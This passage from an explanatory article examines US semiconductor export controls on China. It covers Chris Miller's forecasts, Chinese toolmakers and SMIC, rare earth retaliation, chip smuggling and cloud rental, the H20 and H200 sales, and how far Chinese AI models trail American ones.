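Miller found the timing of the October 2022 rules surprising, but not their direction. He told Weisenthal and Alloway that suspicion of China's chip industry had been growing in the Pentagon and the Commerce Department since the late Obama years, whoever was president. The American military's advantage around Taiwan had shrunk, China had become more important in electronics, and Beijing was subsidising its chipmakers heavily. He told Noahpinion that slowing China's computing was one of the few ways to affect its military over the next five to ten years. He did not favour keeping the controls in reserve as a threat, because the threat of sanctions had failed to stop Russia from invading Ukraine.

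Miller expected China to buy far fewer foreign tools in the short term, since there was "no point in buying half a production line". He was wrong. China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to nearly $50 billion in 2024, according to SEMI, the equipment industry's trade body. Chinese companies stocked up before the rules could tighten, and they built many fabs for older chips, which the rules largely allowed.

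By his 2023 Noahpinion interview, Miller was urging caution about major new controls. He thought the existing ones would probably delay China at the cutting edge, but that controls on older technology would work less well because China could replace more of it. He also wanted American companies to keep receiving the billions of dollars a year that China was still spending on their chips. The MATCH Act's ban on some tools for older chips goes against this advice, though less clearly for immersion DUV tools, which China still struggles to make.

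### Chinese substitutes

Miller told Noahpinion that Xi Jinping had wanted to end China's reliance on American chips since at least 2014 and was already spending vast sums on it before the controls. He was answering critics who say the controls give China a reason to make its own replacements for what it used to buy, an argument he said "gets the chronology backward". He had yet to hear why the controls would make China's spending more effective.

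A plausible reason, though, is that Chinese fabs' incentives changed. Before 2022, Beijing wanted them to buy Chinese tools, but they preferred better foreign ones. Once they could lose their foreign suppliers at any time, they had their own reasons to test local machines and help fix them. That gives Chinese toolmakers some of the close work with customers that Miller said they lacked. Revenue at Naura, the largest of them, doubled between 2022 and 2024, to about 30 billion yuan ($4 billion). Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

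According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and China could not quickly make enough of them. The quality of these tools matters most in flash memory, where companies add capacity by stacking layers and don't need EUV. YMTC, the Chinese memory maker that was about to supply Apple when the controls arrived, has since gone well past the controls' 128-layer limit.

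Logic is harder. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns in several DUV exposures, with later exposures filling the gaps between lines already printed. Every extra exposure costs money and can be misaligned. Suppose a chip has ten fine layers and each exposure succeeds 99 percent of the time. About 90 percent of the chips would be usable with one EUV exposure per layer, compared with 67 percent with four DUV exposures per layer.

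SMIC has still advanced further than many people expected. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in a Huawei phone in 2023. In December 2025 it found one made with a newer process, which was still less dense than the 5-nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung introduced in 2020. SMIC doesn't publish yields for these chips. The *Financial Times* reported in early 2024 that they were less than a third of TSMC's, and that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more. Rough outside estimates mostly put SMIC's advanced output in 2025 at tens of thousands of wafers a month. Its total revenue that year was about $9 billion, mostly from older chips, compared with TSMC's $122 billion.

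China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV appeared in 2019. China should be quicker because it is copying existing technology, but a prototype that produces EUV light is still far from one that can make chips in a commercial fab.

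The controls have probably sped up China's toolmaking while holding back its most advanced chips. How long the delay lasts depends heavily on lithography, including the DUV machines China already has. Some experts think those machines would stop working within a year without foreign servicing. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because ASML's field engineers in China are mostly Chinese and could stay and work for the fabs. Chinese companies may also be able to supply some of the parts, such as lasers.

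### Lost sales and research

American toolmakers fund research from sales, and China is one of their largest markets. Lam Research expected the October 2022 rules to reduce its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. It was spending about 9 percent of its revenue on research, so at that rate the loss would have cut its research budget by roughly $200 million.

Lam's research budget grew from about $1.6 billion in its 2022 financial year to about $2.1 billion in 2025. The AI boom and China's purchases of tools for older chips both helped. But Lam might have spent even more without the controls. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024 that American suppliers to newly restricted Chinese companies had lost about $130 billion in combined market value. Still, there is little sign so far of the spiral critics feared, in which lost sales lead to less research and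 then to worse products. That spiral would become more likely if Chinese toolmakers took over the market for older chips, where American companies still earn much of their Chinese revenue.

### Retaliation through minerals

Miller's expectations about retaliation have proved the least accurate. China had done almost nothing in response to the Huawei restrictions, which he took as a sign that Beijing thought it would lose more than it gained by retaliating. He told Weisenthal and Alloway that China would feel more pressure to respond this time but had no obviously good way to do so.

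China found its own chokepoint in minerals. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which some specialised chips require. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a day after Washington announced new controls on chipmaking tools. Rare earths gave China a stronger position. It refines 91 percent of the world's supply, according to *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*, from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy. Because new refineries also take years to build, rare earths meet all the conditions for a chokepoint.

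In April 2025, in response to American tariffs rather than chip controls, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing some of them. By May its magnet exports had fallen 73.4 percent from a year earlier, to 1,239 tonnes, according to S&P Global (2026). That October, days after the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced much broader controls, including its own version of the American foreign direct product rule, which covered goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

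Washington made concessions. It had already lifted the restrictions on design software in the summer in return for rare earths, and in November it suspended the subsidiaries rule while China suspended its October controls. The pause in new tool controls may have been another concession, although the Trump administration had other reasons to want a trade deal.

The White House said Beijing had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its rare earth controls, but China kept the April ones, according to *China's grip on rare earths remains tight amid Xi-Trump showdown*. Magnet exports had recovered to 5,238 tonnes by March 2026, while exports of yttrium, dysprosium and terbium were still down by about half (Mining Weekly's *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026)). Global Trade Alert found that the United States had received no yttrium since the truce. The quantities involved are small,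 but aircraft engines and chipmaking equipment need these elements.

China's controls have the same weakness as America's, which is that they encourage customers to find other suppliers. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that the United States has responded with billions of dollars in financing, guaranteed purchases and a price floor of $110 a kilogram. Until the projects it supports produce enough, each country can hurt the other, and neither has agreed to more than a short truce. China has suspended its October rare earth controls only until January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)) and its gallium and germanium ban until 27 January (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). Beijing has already warned of countermeasures to Washington's November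 rule on data centres, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

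## What limits on chips do to AI development

A company trains an AI model by having processors work through huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the data well. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Training and inference both require compute, the processing power that AI chips supply. A developer without enough compute has to train a smaller model, take longer, serve fewer people or find a more efficient method.

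### How many chips a training run needs

Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Dividing that by what one chip can do in the time available gives the number of chips:

*chips = operations ÷ (speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds)*

The biggest AI training runs of 2023 and 2024 took about 5 × 10^25 operations. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds), so a developer needs about 16,000 chips to finish such a run in that time. With chips a quarter as fast, it needs about 64,000, or it can use 16,000 and wait almost a year.

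The Chinese company DeepSeek used far fewer chips to train V3, a model it released in December 2024. It used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia designed to fit under the October 2022 limits. The run took less than two months, but it used only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth as many as the example, and the chips ran at about a third of their top speed, so V3 is consistent with the calculation. V3 was surprisingly good for a model trained with so few operations. DeepSeek's published figures leave out earlier experiments, which can use more compute than the final run.

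The calculation leaves out the difficulty of making thousands of chips work together. The chips constantly exchange results, so a cluster of 64,000 slow chips needs more cabling than one of 16,000 fast chips, has more parts that can fail, and uses more electricity. Huawei sells a system that links 384 of its Ascend 910C processors. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that it was about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip rack but drew nearly four times the power. China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries because it builds power plants quickly.

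Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a model needs. In February 2023 Miller co-hosted a ChinaTalk conversation with Lennart Heim, a researcher then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and asked him how to measure this effect. In the first part of the transcript, *AI Compute 101* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), Heim said that better algorithms had contributed about as much as extra compute to progress in image recognition. Even so, the compute used in leading training runs had doubled every six months for a decade, or 16-fold every two years, while Moore's law only doubles the transistors on a chip in that time. Chips designed for AI closed part of the gap, and higher spending closed much of the rest. Heim put the cost of training one large Google model at $9 million to $14 million. Miller pointed out that big technology firms could easily afford $1 billion, and they have since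 spent far more than that on single data centres.

### Smuggled and rented chips

When Schneider asked whether China could smuggle the chips it needed, Miller doubted it. "A thousand chips do not make a data center — nor does 10,000," he said in the second part of the transcript, which Welch and Schneider (2023) published as *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations*. He argued that data centres are visible from space and that smuggled chips would end up in perhaps a hundred of them, making the chips much easier to trace than cocaine. Schneider replied that a hundred distributors might first spread the chips across 10,000 or more places.

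Miller was too dismissive of 10,000 chips. If they were H100s, they could finish the example run in about five months. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Tracing them has also been difficult. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, the consultant Jimmy Goodrich described reports that Nvidia had inspected a data centre once, and that its operators then packed up everything and shipped it out. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China, and alleged that they had set up dummy servers for inspectors. American officials can't inspect data centres inside China, so they have to catch smugglers along the route, where the distributors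 Schneider mentioned operate.

Heim worried more about a legal route, in which a Chinese company could rent chips in Arizona over the internet and train its model there. Miller added that Alibaba's data centres outside China could legally buy the restricted chips. By January 2025, providing Chinese companies with computing power abroad was a large business. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and other Chinese firms.

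That month the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could buy AI chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Most countries were in a middle group. Companies could ship up to about 1,700 H100s to a buyer there with little paperwork, but larger shipments counted towards a national limit of about 50,000 unless the operator passed a security review. A cloud company such as Microsoft could get one approval covering every country in the middle group if it kept at least half its AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one of those countries.

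Miller thought the rule could be read as either a major escalation or a natural extension of the existing controls. The national limit of 50,000 H100s was fairly generous, enough for a country to carry out three of the example runs in 90 days. Heim pointed out that the rule still did not stop Chinese companies from using chips remotely.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and it formally repealed most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. In the same document, it restricted the cloud route by requiring exporters to get a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million on the government's processing score, for one data centre or several linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800,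 so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, which would take more than five years to finish the example run. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for any advanced AI chips, although American-owned companies can avoid this.

This closes much of the gap that Heim described in 2023, on paper. It will work only if data centre operators find out who their customers really are, but a Chinese company has good reason to rent through a firm registered outside China.

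### From training to inference

Around the end of 2024, Miller began to question what the controls were for. AI companies had started releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that a reply that once took a second might now take ten. A company with the same chips can then serve only a tenth as many people at once.

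Miller said that two years earlier they had thought about AI progress mainly in terms of training. At that time, officials could justify controls by naming a dangerous system they did not want China to train. He suggested that controls that limited the infrastructure for running a model with a million uses would have more to do with productivity than with any particular military threat. Schneider thought longer reasoning strengthened the case for controls, because a country would need more compute for almost everything. He may be right, but that broad need for compute also makes the controls harder to present as a narrow security measure.

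Miller also wondered whether China was short of chips. Renting AI processors reportedly cost less there than in the United States, and most big Chinese technology companies had not raised their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as Google or Microsoft. Both could mean that demand was weak. The doubt was reasonable in 2024, but later events have weakened it. In February 2025, Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure, and in November Tencent said it would spend less that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips.

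### The H20 and high-bandwidth memory

The difference between training and inference became a practical problem for Washington with Nvidia's H20, a processor Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its chip limits in October 2023. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's processing speed but more high-bandwidth memory, because the rules did not limit memory speed.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second (16-bit) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
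|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 2,250 | about 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | 3.2 |

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. For each token, the chip reads the model's active parameters from memory. If these take up 40 gigabytes, the H20 can read them 100 times a second, the H100 about 84 times and the 910C 80 times. This makes the H20 the fastest of the three for a single user, despite its slow arithmetic. Its advantage shrinks when a server handles many users together, because each reading of the parameters then serves all of them and arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

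The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow them in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Heim, by then at the RAND Corporation, told Schneider in August that allowing the sales was a mistake, mainly because Nvidia might sell a million H20s in China, while American officials expected Huawei to make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Renting compute to Chinese companies had troubled him in 2023, but he now preferred it to selling them chips, provided that Americans ran the data centres, because an American cloud provider could cut them off later.

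In the same conversation, Miller spent more time on who would gain from the sales. He said that selling chips to China helps Nvidia but hurts American AI companies by strengthening their competitors. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had argued that America should get China "addicted" to its technology. Miller asked how dependent China would let itself become, and whether Washington could use that dependence. Heim thought the dependence would not last, because China wanted its own chips regardless and moving away from Nvidia's software would be a one-time effort for companies.

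Beijing was already warning companies about the H20. Miller suggested that it might fear spying, want to help Huawei, or hope to pressure Nvidia into lobbying for further concessions. According to reports at the time, China also wanted Washington to allow sales of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States had banned in December 2024. Heim said that if he were running China, he would ask for the memory before H20s, because it would help Huawei make better chips.

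### How much Huawei can make

On paper, a 910C is about four fifths as fast as an H100 and a third as fast as a B200. Huawei's bigger problem is quantity. Heim estimated that American companies would produce about 10 million AI chips in 2025, or 50 for every one of Huawei's. Some of Huawei's chips were also made outside China. TechInsights found that TSMC had probably made the processor in the 910B, an earlier model, although American rules forbade it. Heim told ChinaTalk that the processor was so much larger than a phone chip that any engineer should have noticed. CSIS later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of these processors through intermediaries, and each 910C uses two.

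Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory may limit production. SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT, China's main DRAM producer, could make about 2 million stacks of this memory that year. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so that is enough for 250,000 chips, and memory for the rest would have to come from stockpiles or smugglers. Huawei has announced its own high-bandwidth memory, which it says will match the speed of the H20's memory in a processor due at the end of 2026.

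Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output of computing power was about 5 percent of Nvidia's, and that this share would fall to 2 percent by 2027 as Nvidia's chips improved faster. China's share of the compute in use is larger because its companies also have imported chips. The research group Epoch AI compiled a database of AI supercomputers and found in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in it and China about 15 percent. These shares are rough because the database covers at most a fifth of the world's total and Chinese companies have become more secretive about their clusters.

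Software also causes difficulties. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips but, after repeated technical failures, had gone back to Nvidia's for training and used Huawei's for inference.

### What Washington sells now

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 and has faster memory. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), issued in January, officials would consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case if sellers met certain security conditions. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reports that a House committee responded by approving a bill that would ban sales of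 the newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, for at least two years and let Congress review other sales.

Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the government approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If the approved chips all matched the H200, they could carry out about 55 of the example runs at once. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) puts Tencent's share at 150,000 chips, which could carry out nine runs on the same assumption. The committee also said Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for smugglers.

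Few of these chips seem to have reached China. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (EconoTimes, 2026), and in July a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The following month, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Beijing was licensing imports case by case, most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, and Chinese chips led the domestic market.

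This counts against Lutnick's argument, because Washington offered China a much better chip than the H20 and Beijing chose to limit how many its companies could import. Beijing's limit also means American controls are no longer the only cause of China's chip shortage.

### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In late 2026 the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, but they are still some months behind the strongest American ones. The leading American companies also have better models they have not released, so the real gap may be larger.

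Critics of the controls see a seven-month lag as evidence that the controls failed. Chinese developers nearly kept up with much less compute, partly by using it more efficiently. They can also learn directly from American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fake accounts to collect its model's answers for training. Limits on chips do little to prevent this kind of copying.

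Heim argued at the end of 2024 that DeepSeek's success did not prove the controls had failed. The company had reportedly bought 20,000 of Nvidia's older A100s before the controls, and Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023. He argued that without the controls, Chinese companies would have had more and better chips, and the gap with the United States would have been smaller. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave this view some support in a 2024 interview, saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been an issue.

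Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, but Heim did predict that the gap might widen again once training runs needed far more chips than Chinese companies had in stock. Two years later there is no clear sign of that. The test was unfair because Chinese companies could buy H20s for much of that time and rent better chips abroad until November 2026. Still, there is only weak evidence that the controls have held back the quality of China's best models.

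There is stronger evidence that a chip shortage limits how widely Chinese companies can offer those models. Heim told ChinaTalk that a company with ten times a rival's compute could have ten times as many AI agents working for it, even if their models were equally good. In February 2025, weeks after its new reasoning model made it famous worldwide, DeepSeek stopped selling software developers more credit for its service because it was short of servers.
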